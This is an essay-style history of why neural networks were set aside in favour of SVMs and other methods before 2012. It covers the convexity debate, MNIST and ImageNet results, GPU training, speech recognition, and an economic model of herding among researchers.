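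They had other money too. In the 2000s, LeCun's laboratory at New York University and a company called Net-Scale Technologies took part in a US government-funded project to let mobile robots find their way through rough outdoor terrain using only cameras. Theirs was one of eight participating groups, so the funder was at least willing to let neural networks compete. The others included Stanford and SRI, whose researchers had given up on neural networks for the robot Shakey 40 years earlier.

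Before 2004, industry did more than any research institute to sustain LeCun's work. He stayed at Bell Labs and its successor at AT&T until 2002, and the cheque readers gave the work an obvious commercial use. His colleagues at the same laboratory developed the SVM, which later rivalled neural networks for researchers' attention. In Japan, Fukushima and Amari were still working on neural networks.

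Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, worked on recurrent networks and later on convolutional ones, which it trained on graphics processors. According to his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, his group's winning entry in the 2011 traffic sign contest made half as many errors as people did, and LeCun was a co-author of the next best machine entry. However, the contest took place at IJCNN, a conference for neural network researchers, so the win is better evidence of how well the method worked than of its acceptance outside that field.

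The group around Hinton also tried to change opinion. According to Cardon and colleagues, after NIPS rejected their papers in 2007, they organised an unofficial meeting at the Hyatt hotel in Vancouver and arranged transport for participants. By then LeCun had begun to joke that machine learning suffered from an epidemic of "convexitis", and that year he gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" The meeting shows that the group was still outside the official programme but expected enough people at NIPS to be curious.

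Four years later, neural networks had four sessions of their own at ICML. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* described this as a possible comeback, more than a year before the ImageNet result. Its author had a paper in those sessions and so was not a neutral observer, but the number of sessions can be checked in the conference programme. In machine learning, at least, the worst of the neglect was over before 2012. Computer vision was slower to change, as LeCun found from his CVPR reviews a few months later.

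## Did the results of the time justify preferring other methods?

Abu-Mostafa (1995) wrote that neural networks had been the "model of choice" in machine learning for the past ten years because they were flexible and simple to train. Support vector machines later displaced them. Isabelle Guyon, Vladimir Vapnik and Bernhard Boser had introduced the method at Bell Labs in 1992, and Corinna Cortes and others refined it.

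### How a support vector machine works

In its simplest form, an SVM is a threshold unit like the mail filter, but it chooses the weights differently. The perceptron rule stops at the first weights that get every example right. For the mail filter these were 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 2, which left the stranger's message exactly on the boundary. An SVM uses the boundary with the widest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest example on either side. The two messages differ only in whether the sender is in the address book, so the SVM gives the other two inputs a weight of 0 and puts the boundary halfway along the third.

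To state this exactly, let yᵢ be 1 if example i is junk and −1 if it is ordinary mail, and let xᵢ be its inputs. The weights w and threshold θ must satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ − θ) ≥ 1 for every example. The nearest examples then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight arrow, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest arrow that meets the conditions. For the mail filter, this gives weights of 0, 0 and −2, a threshold of −1 and a margin of ½. If no boundary gets every example right, the SVM minimises

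½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ − θ)).

The sum penalizes each example inside the margin or on the wrong side, and C sets the weight of the penalty. This function is convex, meaning a straight line between two points on its surface never passes below the surface. It is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest value wherever it starts.

A straight boundary cannot compute exclusive-or unless the product of the two inputs is added as a third input. A kernel adds many such products without calculating each one. The SVM's solution depends on the examples only through the similarity of each pair, a·b, and replacing this with (1 + a·b)⁹ has the same effect as adding every product of up to nine inputs. An image of 784 pixels has more than 10²⁰ such products, but the kernel takes 784 multiplications and a ninth power for each pair of images. In a black-and-white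 picture, each product is one of Minsky and Papert's masks. This SVM is therefore a perceptron with every mask of up to nine points, and it still cannot compute the parity of ten points.

Once trained, the SVM compares a new input with the support vectors, which are the training examples on or inside the margin, and takes a weighted sum of the similarities. In an interview with Piatetsky (2014), *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, LeCun described this as a two-layer system whose first layer simply stores examples. He recalled getting into trouble for calling it "glorified template matching".

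### The convexity objection

Training even a tiny neural network is a non-convex problem. LeCun used a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which has to return 0.5 for 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. Without the S-shaped curves, its output is the input times both weights, w₁ and w₂, and its squared error over the two examples is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². The error is zero when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is ½ halfway between these solutions, where both weights are 0. The slope there is also zero, so training that started exactly there would never change the weights. In larger networks with curved units, training can also get stuck in local minima.

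If a support vector machine (SVM) does badly, the researcher knows that training found the best weights, so the fault must lie with the data, the kernel or the penalty. If a neural network does badly, the cause could also be the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of training passes. A good result is ambiguous too, because an expert may have kept adjusting these settings until the network beat its rivals. Others who try to repeat the work may fail without knowing why. Blum and Rivest's 1988 proof also made it unlikely that anyone would find a fast training method that always works.

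Vapnik's theory added an argument about performance on new examples. A method's capacity is, roughly, the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. A method with great capacity can memorise its training set and learn nothing useful. Vapnik had proved limits on how much worse a method could do on new examples than on its training set, depending on its capacity and the number of training examples. His *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* proposed choosing a method's capacity to balance this risk against its training errors, and illustrated the idea with zip codes. LeCun told Piatetsky that Vapnik worried that networks had no way of controlling capacity as good as that of SVMs.

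Statisticians had a related complaint, that very flexible methods need a great many examples. Restricting a method reduces the number but builds in assumptions that may be wrong. In the early 1990s, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat tested this trade-off on artificial data and handwritten numerals in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They suggested that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems. They thought the hard part was finding the right representation, and that learning alone was unlikely to find it from a realistic number of examples.

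These were serious reasons to prefer an SVM when the two methods were about equally accurate. They were much weaker when the network was clearly more accurate, because SVM training guarantees the best weights for a given kernel, but the kernel itself may be a poor choice. Even the best template matcher may be worse than a poorly optimised network with a more suitable design.

Some of the preference probably had more to do with prestige than with results. Tom Mitchell, the author of a standard machine learning textbook, recalled while interviewing LeCun on his podcast *Machine Learning* that people took care to say they worked on "principled" Bayesian methods. The statistician Leo Breiman complained about the same tendency in his own field, writing that universities had given the glamour to mathematical models and theorems, "no matter how irrelevant" (Breiman, 1995). In the same essay he found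 it puzzling that networks with so many weights did not simply memorise their training data, and that backpropagation did not end up in poor local minima. Others cited both problems as reasons to expect networks to fail.

### LeCun's reply

LeCun gave the fullest answer late, in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), where he told the NIPS community that its insistence on convexity often led to models that were far too large or took too long to train. A kernel method may have to compare every training example with every other. This requires about 53 million comparisons for the 7,291 digits that LeCun used in 1989, but 3.6 billion for 60,000 digits. One pass of backpropagation through the larger set takes only about eight times as long as through the smaller one.

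He also pointed out that researchers in speech and handwriting recognition already used non-convex methods because they worked better. A theorem shows that kernel machines can approximate any function, but he replied that it does not establish how large the machine must be. He thought a machine that compares raw pixels with stored templates was hopelessly inefficient for recognising an object regardless of its position, lighting and background.

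According to LeCun, local minima were most harmful when a network was only just large enough for its task. He recommended making the network much larger than necessary and discouraging extreme weights during training, so that many of its minima would be equally good. Some of these minima are the same solution with the hidden units reordered. A network with a single layer of ten hidden units, for example, has 3,628,800 equivalent versions of every solution in which all ten units differ. LeCun also rejected the complaint that only he could make such networks work, citing Mike O'Neill, a programmer who had published his own version online.

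LeCun went too far when he summed up his position as "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong," because the evidence did not contradict the theorems. Vapnik's limits cover the worst case, and a network can do better than that without breaking them. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* had already reported experiments from 1990 in which networks trained on some simple functions improved much faster with more examples than the worst-case formula guaranteed. LeCun had a better case when he called the theory inadequate. Researchers could not use it to work out which networks would succeed, but they could find out by experiment, so the theory was a poor reason to ignore experimental results.

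The theory was not much use for choosing an SVM either. LeCun claimed in 2014, in answers collected in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, that nobody used the theoretical limits to choose between models, and that everyone sensible tested the models on examples held back from training. Rich Caruana's group at Cornell did so in at least one of its large comparisons of methods, the 2008 study, where it chose the kernel and the value of C for each SVM on held-back examples, just as it chose the size of each network.

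### Handwritten digits

The usual test for the two methods was MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun tested convolutional networks on it. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a stroke detector learned in one place works everywhere. His 2007 talk lists error rates for methods that received the raw images. Some researchers had enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits.

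| Copies added to the training set | Network without convolution | SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60% | 1.40% | 0.80% |
| Shifted, tilted or stretched | 1.10% | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Bent irregularly, as if drawn on rubber | 0.70% | None listed | 0.40% |

When trained without distorted copies of the digits, the SVM made 20 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on 10,000 digits, a gap that could be due to chance. The convolutional network made 60 fewer than the SVM, but that result dates from 2005 or 2006. LeCun's 1998 paper reported an error rate of 0.95% for its convolutional network. All the other network results in the table come from the 2003 paper by Simard and colleagues.

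In the autumn of 2002, the best published result on MNIST came from an SVM, even though LeCun had designed his convolutional networks for that task. His 2014 remark that SVMs "never really managed to beat" them on it is therefore not quite right. In 1998, his standard convolutional network and the best SVM both had an error rate of 0.8% when trained with distorted copies of the digits, and a combination of several networks reached 0.7%. In 2002, Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf brought an SVM down to 0.56% by straightening the digits first and training on shifted copies. Simard and colleagues regained the lead for networks a year later with 0.40%.

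Error rates differ as much between the table's rows as between its columns. Training on the irregularly bent copies cut the ordinary network's errors by more than half, without any change to the network. This suggested that the networks of the time were short of data and would improve a good deal with more.

Networks took more effort to set up. LeCun told Mitchell that he had to program everything from scratch, and that he and a student, Léon Bottou, spent about six months in 1987 writing software to simulate networks. He arrived at Bell Labs the following year with the code ready, got a large computer and the zip code digits, a "huge" collection for the time, and beat all earlier results on them within two months. Few other researchers had that software or equipment. SVM users did not need to invent an architecture, but to get the best results with SVMs, DeCoste and Schölkopf also had to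 straighten the digits and generate shifted copies.

### Pictures of objects

Convolutional networks had a much larger advantage on photographs of toys, which LeCun's group took from many angles and under different lighting. The programs had to name the category of toys they had not seen in training. With plain backgrounds, an SVM given the raw pixels misclassified 11.6% of the images and the convolutional network 5.8%. The group then shifted the toys, added cluttered backgrounds and trained both methods on 291,600 images. The SVM's error rate rose to 43.3% and the network's to 7.8%.

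The most informative result came from combining the two methods. When the group replaced the trained network's last layer with an SVM, the error rate fell to 5.9%. The SVM evidently classified well when given useful features, but could not extract them from the pixels by itself.

These figures come from an advocate of neural networks, and they do not show which method was best for vision in practice. Computer vision researchers rarely gave an SVM raw pixels. They first calculated features that experts had designed, such as the direction of edges in each part of the image. On the field's standard tests, networks had to compete with these features and had little data from which to learn their own. Caltech 101, one of these tests, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, or fewer than 100 per category on average. LeCun admitted in 2014 that convolutional networks had been "OK but not great"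 on such tests. A vision researcher who looked only at these results had good reason to prefer SVMs, but the results on the toy photographs suggested that this could change with enough examples.

### Other kinds of data

Most machine learning problems did not involve images. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compared ten methods on 11 data sets in *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms*, which they called the first comprehensive study since the early 1990s. The data sets had about 50 attributes on average, such as measurements of a patch of forest. Combinations of many decision trees did best. SVMs and neural networks came next, with similar results.

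That study trained every method on only 5,000 examples, even where hundreds of thousands were available. *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008) removed this limit and tested methods on 11 problems, including spam filtering and predicting where birds would appear. The problems had between 761 and 685,569 attributes. Each method's score was divided by the median score for that problem, so 1 is typical and higher is better.

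| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random forests (combined decision trees) | 1.0102 |
| Neural networks | 1.0039 |
| Boosted decision trees | 1.0031 |
| SVMs | 1.0031 |
| Perceptrons | 0.9821 |

Networks came second overall because they did consistently well on all three measures of performance, although they were not first or second on any of them. These were ordinary networks of the 1980s kind, with only 8, 16 or 32 hidden units. The difference between networks and SVMs is far too small to matter, but the result rules out the idea that networks had become obsolete for everyday use. If researchers left neural networks to get better accuracy on such data, they should have switched to decision trees.

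SVMs were not obviously easier to use on large problems either. Caruana and colleagues noted that standard programs for SVMs with kernels "simply cannot handle" some of their data, so they used an approximate program and stopped each run after 30 minutes. They tried ten kernels with 13 values of C each, which comes to 65 hours for one data set. For the networks, they tried nine combinations of size and learning rate. They did not report the time per network, so these figures don't show which method took longer overall, but they clearly still had to search for good SVM settings even though SVM training is a convex problem.

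### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, the main alternative to neural networks in the 1990s was the hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats an utterance as a sequence of unseen states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound. The standard system used a mixture of bell curves to describe the sounds each state produces. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan developed a hybrid in which a neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound from a short stretch of the recording, and the Markov model then found the most likely sequence.

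Neural networks and conventional systems had similar error rates in speech recognition in the 1990s. In 1994 Tony Robinson of Cambridge University got an error rate of about 26% with a recurrent network on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences used to test how well systems identify individual speech sounds. Good conventional systems of the decade came within a couple of percentage points of this, some above and some below. Laboratories had spent years refining their conventional systems, so similar results gave them little reason to start again with networks that were slow to train.

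Convexity had little to do with this choice. In a second talk, LeCun (2007) said that a method of training nonlinear speech models directly to tell utterances apart went back to work by Bengio in 1992 and Bourlard in 1994. The conventional systems that adopted this training were not convex either, and LeCun challenged the NIPS audience to try modelling speech sounds with a convex method.

### The bets at Bell Labs

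Vapnik and Larry Jackel, his department head at Bell Labs, made two bets about neural networks on 14 March 1995, each for a fancy dinner. LeCun signed as the witness. In the first, Jackel bet that within five years people would understand quantitatively why large networks trained on large databases worked as well as they did, with clear conditions and limits. In the second, Vapnik bet that within ten years nobody in their right mind would be using neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

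In 1995 Larry Jackel bet Vladimir Vapnik that by 2000 there would be a theory explaining why large neural networks worked well. Vapnik won. In 2007 Yann LeCun still conceded that the standard way of training networks had no good theoretical guarantees. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes an experiment, carried out more than 20 years after the bet, that showed how much remained unexplained. Researchers trained a large network on photographs with random labels, and it learned to reproduce 95.2% of the labels. Because the network could memorise almost anything, limits based on its capacity could not explain why such networks also do well on new photographs when the labels are real. Jackel won a second bet, in which Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody sensible would use networks like those of 1995. Banks were still reading cheques in the early 2000s with networks that LeCun's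 group had designed in the 1990s.

Vapnik, the leading theorist of the SVM, correctly predicted that the theory would not arrive in time, but he wrongly expected that people would therefore stop using the networks. He lost his bet that they would stop, but he could have won it even if neural networks had a future, since better networks could have replaced those of 1995. A later handout by Vapnik lists neural networks beside SVMs as methods of the 1990s that could generalise from data with very many attributes.

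### Not the best tool, or no future

The results reasonably supported the view that neural networks were not the best tool for most work in 2000. With a few thousand examples of ordinary tabular data, an SVM was about as accurate as a network and gave the same result each time it was trained. The most accurate method for recognising digits changed over time, and no method was clearly best for speech. The main exception was recognising objects from many labelled images, where networks did much better, but few researchers had such data before the mid-2000s. Most also could not train larger networks. LeCun's 1998 digit reader had 60,000 adjustable weights, and according to Understanding AI, no chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network a thousand times larger.

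A forecast that networks had no future needed evidence about what would happen as data and computers improved, and most of that evidence was against the forecast. Training on distorted copies of examples had shown that networks gained a lot from additional data. As training sets grew, the computation needed for kernel methods increased faster than the computation needed for networks, and computers were getting faster every year. If LeCun was right that local minima mattered less in large networks, the convexity objection would also become weaker with time. He only made this argument in 2007, but the successful networks of the late 1980s had already shown that gradient descent often worked well despite local minima.

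The best technical reason for pessimism was that gradients shrank in networks with many layers. Nobody had a general solution in 2000, and it was sensible to doubt that one would come soon. Optimists could not yet point to a very deep network that was clearly better than its rivals on a hard problem. But few laboratories were trying to build one, so the lack of success was only weak evidence that building one was impossible, and the future of deeper networks was still an open question.

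A researcher choosing a method for a two-year project could reasonably pick an SVM without answering that question. A reviewer who rejected a network because its training was not convex, regardless of its error rate, was in effect answering it for other people. The results of the time supported that rejection much less than they supported the researcher's choice.

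## What changed researchers' minds from 2006 onwards?

Opinion changed in stages. In 2006 a new training procedure persuaded a fairly small group of researchers to try networks with several hidden layers again. Graphics processors then made it practical to train much larger ones. Speech recognition groups at three big companies switched to neural networks between 2009 and 2012, and computer vision researchers followed after the ImageNet contest of October 2012.

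### Training one layer at a time

When backpropagation starts from badly scaled random weights, the layers near the input receive hardly any error signal. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) avoided this problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* by first training each layer separately, a step called pretraining.

Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units, one layer of hidden units, and no connections within either layer. The visible units start with the values of an image's pixels. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns on with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the total. The program then runs the same connections backwards to reconstruct the image from the hidden units, and works out the hidden units once more from the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to

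⟨vh⟩ for the data − ⟨vh⟩ for the reconstruction,

where v and h are the states of the two units it joins and the brackets stand for an average over examples.

An example with two pixels and one hidden unit shows how weights can be adjusted without labels. Both pixels are on, and their weights to the hidden unit are 1 and −1. The weighted sum is 0, so the hidden unit turns on with probability 0.5. If it does, the reconstruction turns the first pixel on with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. With these values, the hidden unit's probability of turning on becomes 0.61. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.73 × 0.61) = 0.06 and the second by 0.1 × (1 − 0.27 × 0.61) = 0.08. The second rises more because the reconstruction was worse for that pixel.

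Once the first layer has learned to reconstruct images, the researcher freezes its weights and uses the states of its hidden units as training data for a second machine, then repeats the process for each further layer. A final stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts all the layers together. The 2006 paper used a slow procedure related to the training of Boltzmann machines for this stage, but later work mostly used backpropagation.

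Hinton and colleagues tested a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on the MNIST digits. Pretraining took a few hours per layer and gave an error rate of 2.49%. Fine-tuning brought the total training time to about a week and lowered the rate to 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for an SVM and 1.51% for the best ordinary network with two hidden layers. The lead over the SVM was only 15 digits in 10,000, which could easily be chance. When the researchers trained the network for another six weeks, its error rate varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. They had also chosen a version of the task in which no method could use the layout of the image. Convolutional networks, which do use it, had reached 0.40% three years earlier by training on distorted copies of the images as well.

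This was weak as a contest result, but it was better evidence that a network with several fully connected hidden layers could learn at all, which many people had come to doubt. Hinton and colleagues also argued that learning to model images reduces overfitting. A digit's label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, whereas the image carries far more, so the network can set many more weights without simply memorising its examples. They also proved that if each layer is trained exactly, adding another never lowers a certain bound on the probability that the model gives to the data. They acknowledged that their faster, approximate training voided this guarantee, but the theorem may still have helped their case in a field that valued guarantees.

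### Graphics processors

The chips in ordinary computers do most of their calculations one after another. Graphics processors, designed for video games, have hundreds of small cores that work at the same time. The weighted totals of the units in a layer do not depend on each other, so the cores can calculate them all at once. It is hard to split up training by giving each core different examples, because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one. Until 2007, programmers had to write such calculations as graphics operations to run them on these chips. Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them program its chips for general use.

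In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA to pretrain layers of different sizes on a graphics card. The card was 12 times faster than a two-core computer in the smallest comparison and 72 times faster in the largest. For a layer with 45 million weights, it processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while the computer took more than a day. Raina and colleagues could now train a network with about 100 million weights in around a day, whereas the recent networks of this kind they found in the literature had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. These comparisons measured speed and did not show whether larger networks would be more accurate.

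In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Lugano tested whether deep networks really failed with plain backpropagation or "just need more training time". They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits without using convolution or pretraining. Before every pass through the training set, they distorted all the digits afresh, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

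Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and made 35 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The previous record, from a pretrained convolutional network, was 39. This margin is also small, but the result contradicted a common belief much more directly than the 2006 paper had, because the training method was already well known. Depth was probably not the only reason for the improvement, since a network with nine hidden layers but fewer weights made 44 mistakes.

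Training took almost five days on a graphics card. Cireşan and colleagues measured a 40-fold speed-up over an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months. They thought progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

The group then combined several networks. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that averaging networks trained on differently prepared digits beat every published method. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) applied committees of convolutional networks to a range of tasks. Their error rate was 0.54% on the traffic signs and 6.5% on 3,755 different handwritten Chinese characters. The best earlier method for the Chinese characters, which used features designed by experts, had an error rate of 10.01%. A single pass through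 the roughly one million character images took 3.4 hours on a graphics card, and the researchers estimated that a full training run without one would take more than a year.

By February 2012, published results showed deep networks beating other methods on several kinds of image. But all of the images were small, and most showed a single character or sign, so computer vision researchers could still reasonably wonder whether deep networks would also do better on ordinary photographs.

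### Speech recognition

Speech researchers had tried neural networks around 1990 and had mostly gone back to mixtures of bell curves. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) say that networks with one hidden layer had never been good enough to seriously challenge the standard systems, and that the hardware and algorithms of the time could not train deeper ones on large amounts of data. Their account has some authority because it presents the shared views of four research groups, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

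The change began with a workshop at NIPS in December 2009. The Toronto group presented a pretrained network with up to eight hidden layers of a few thousand units each, which it had tested on the TIMIT recordings. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the network was only slightly better than the best existing system. But researchers at Microsoft found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which gave them a reason to continue because it suggested that the network had picked up something the other system missed.

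Speech laboratories could also switch to deep networks fairly easily, because they could replace the bell curves with a network and keep the rest of the system, including the part that searches for the most likely sentence. By 2012, three of the four groups had tried this on five large tasks.

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error rate of the conventional system | Error rate of the deep network |
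|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

The error rates are for words, except the Bing figures, which count sentences containing any mistake. Google's conventional system did worse than its network despite having much more training data. On telephone conversations, the network made about a third fewer errors, and a conventional system needed about 2,000 hours of recordings to match what the network achieved with 309 hours.

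These results deserved more weight than any of the digit records because the companies had spent years refining the systems they were replacing and had no obvious reason to favour neural networks. The gains also varied, from a third on telephone calls to about 7% on broadcast news, as one would expect from honest reporting of real tasks.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Princeton and later Stanford, started ImageNet in 2007 to collect labelled photographs of every common kind of object. A mentor told her at the time that she had taken the idea "way too far", and she later said that people in the field "did not believe in data". ImageNet came out in 2009, with a poster at CVPR rather than a talk, and eventually grew to 14 million images.

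The following year Li turned part of it into a contest. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The main measure was the top-five error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among the program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses was fairer than allowing one, because many photographs show more than one object. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, but the improvement in the second year was so small that Li began to wonder whether the contest was too hard.

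*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes the network that won the third contest. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. LeCun's 1998 digit reader had only one layer fewer but a thousandth of the weights. Alex Krizhevsky trained the new network on two graphics cards made for gamers.

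The network had about 50 weights for every training image, so it could easily have memorised its examples. The team reduced this risk by shifting and mirroring the photographs and by using dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time an example is presented. Because a unit can't depend on particular other units being present, it has to learn something more generally useful.

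The winning entry had a top-five error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers that used expert-designed features, had 26.2%. The winner averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet photographs. But a single network trained only on the contest's images got 18.2%, so most of the gap did not come from averaging or extra data. Contestants did not have the labels for the 2012 test images, so they could not easily tune their entries to them.

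Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, to a packed room of vision researchers. One of them told Cardon and colleagues in 2018 that everyone was "floored" to see about ten years of refinement discarded. Some leading researchers objected that the method could not work for recognising objects in general. Others asked whether the network would still recognise an object that had moved within the image. LeCun answered on Krizhevsky's behalf. When Li asked whether these networks were really so different from those LeCun had invented in the 1980s, LeCun said that they were exactly the same.

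Li herself had been incredulous when she first saw the figures. In a passage quoted by Understanding AI, she recalls that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". In Florence, vision researchers objected because they wanted to understand why a program recognised a chair, and they could not learn this from a network with 60 million weights. Their objection was reasonable and remained unresolved, but they changed methods anyway because the difference in accuracy was too large to ignore.

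### The speed of the reversal

The specialists who entered the contest changed their main method within about a year. Hinton's team had the only deep neural network in 2012, but the organisers later reported that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used one. The best top-five error fell to 11.7% that year and to 6.7% in 2014, again with convolutional networks.

Companies moved even faster. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever set up a firm with no product, and Google bought it within months for $44 million. By early 2014 LeCun was directing Facebook's AI laboratory, two years after he withdrew his paper from CVPR.

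The reversal looks slower when measured from other starting points. Six years passed between the pretraining paper and ImageNet, and about three between the speech workshop and the joint paper. In each case researchers switched when they saw a large improvement on a test that their own field used. Records on handwritten digits did not persuade vision researchers, and neither, it seems, did the speech results. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that "what people were convinced by were not theorems; they were experimental results". For example, nobody had proved that local minima were harmless, but researchers saw that large networks rarely got stuck in bad ones.

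### What had been missing

Hinton credits larger data sets and faster processors with turning neural networks from a curiosity into a practical method. His point about processors is hard to dispute. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that an ordinary processor of 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one of 1991, and that a graphics card was another 50 to 100 times faster. By those figures, one of their digit-recognition networks, which trained in 14 hours, would have taken nearly 5,000 years on a 1991 desktop computer. Slow machines also distorted the evidence about neural networks. Le (2012) pointed out that researchers usually shrank their data and networks so that training would finish in a practical time, and that this undermined the learning of high-level features.

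Data is a slightly different case. Li's team first calculated that selecting and labeling the photographs would take more than 18 years. It finished in about two by paying people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then only a couple of years old. Without that service and image search engines, a collection of this size would have been hugely expensive. Even once both existed, most researchers did not think it was worth building. ImageNet could hardly have appeared in 1995, but if researchers had had more faith in data, something like it might have appeared a year or two sooner than it did.

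The delay is harder to excuse for ideas that needed almost no extra resources. One concerned the size of the initial weights. Suppose that each unit feeds n units in the next layer, that the weights start at random around zero with standard deviation s, and that the slope of the units' response is f. The error signal then changes by a factor of roughly f × s × √n for each layer it travels back. If the factor is close to 1, the signal neither fades nor explodes. Xavier Glorot and Bengio published an analysis of this kind in 2010, with a rule for choosing the weights.

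The nine-layer digit network from Lugano shows how much difference this makes. It had 1,000 units in each hidden layer and initial weights between −0.05 and 0.05, so s × √n was 0.91. Its S-shaped curve, which LeCun had used in 1998, had a slope of up to 1.14. The factor was therefore about 1.04, and the signal was still around its original size after eight steps back. With the ordinary sigmoid, whose slope is at most 0.25, the same weights would have left less than a hundred-thousandth of the signal.

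An even simpler change was the rectified linear unit, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so the error signal passes through undiminished however large the input is. Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio showed in 2011 that networks of these units could learn well without pretraining when they had plenty of labelled examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small convolutional network reached a given level of training error six times faster with them than with S-shaped units. Fukushima had used units of this type in 1969, and anyone with a backpropagation program could have tried them in the late 1980s by changing a line or two of code.

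Speech researchers missed something similar when they tested convolutional networks early on and then dropped them. Deng and colleagues think they probably did so because the networks applied the same weights at different moments in time, and the rest of the system already handled variation over time well. Applying the same weights at neighbouring frequencies helped much more, because it allowed for differences between speakers' voices.

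A patient laboratory in the late 1990s could probably have shown that deep networks learn by ordinary backpropagation. In the 2010 experiments, plain networks with as many as 12 million weights got below 1% error on the MNIST digits in under two hours. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the graphics card made training about 40 times faster, and thought that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested networks on MNIST. On those older processors, two hours of training would have taken at least 1,600 hours, or a little over two months, and the full five-day run would have taken about a decade. Showing that deep networks could learn this way would have removed the best technical argument against them, but it would not have produced anything like the ImageNet result.

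Layer-by-layer pretraining, which had started the revival, turned out to be unnecessary for most of what followed. Cireşan and colleagues did not use it, and neither did the ImageNet network. Deng and colleagues concluded that, with a large amount of labelled data, pretraining had mainly brought the initial weights to about the right scale, and that "there are simpler ways of doing this". They described the original speech recipe as the first one that happened to work, based on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training was so slow, even on graphics cards, that nobody could check at the time which parts of the recipe mattered. The 2006 paper was therefore right that deep networks could learn but largely wrong about what training them required, and it may have mattered more as a reason to try again than as a method.

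### Later honours

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. In 2024 Hopfield and Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine, which led to the pretraining method. By 2026 every leading AI system was built on a neural network with many layers, still trained by backpropagation.

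## Was the dismissal herding?

Computer vision researchers changed their main method within about a year of the 2012 contest. Such a quick change suggests that many of them may never have had strong reasons of their own for avoiding neural networks. Economists have two models of how people can come to agree without such reasons, and the processes they describe would leave different evidence in the historical record.

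### Information cascades

Suppose researchers choose in turn between two methods, one of which is better. Each has run a private test that points to the better method 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier choices but not the earlier test results, and follows their own test if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first researcher follows her own test because she has nothing else to go on. The second does the same, because a conflicting result would only balance the first one. If both choose the same method, the third researcher can infer that two tests favoured it. At most one test, his own, counts against it, so he copies them whatever his result. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing about the third's test from his choice and is in the same position, so she copies too, as does everyone after her.

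The first two tests are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two researchers start afresh. The group therefore settles on the worse method with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. If 21 researchers had pooled their tests and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 3% of the time. Copying starts after three or four people on average, and later choices add no information. An outsider who saw 21 people choose the same method and assumed they had chosen independently would put the odds in its favour at over 50 million to one, when the correct figure is about five to one.

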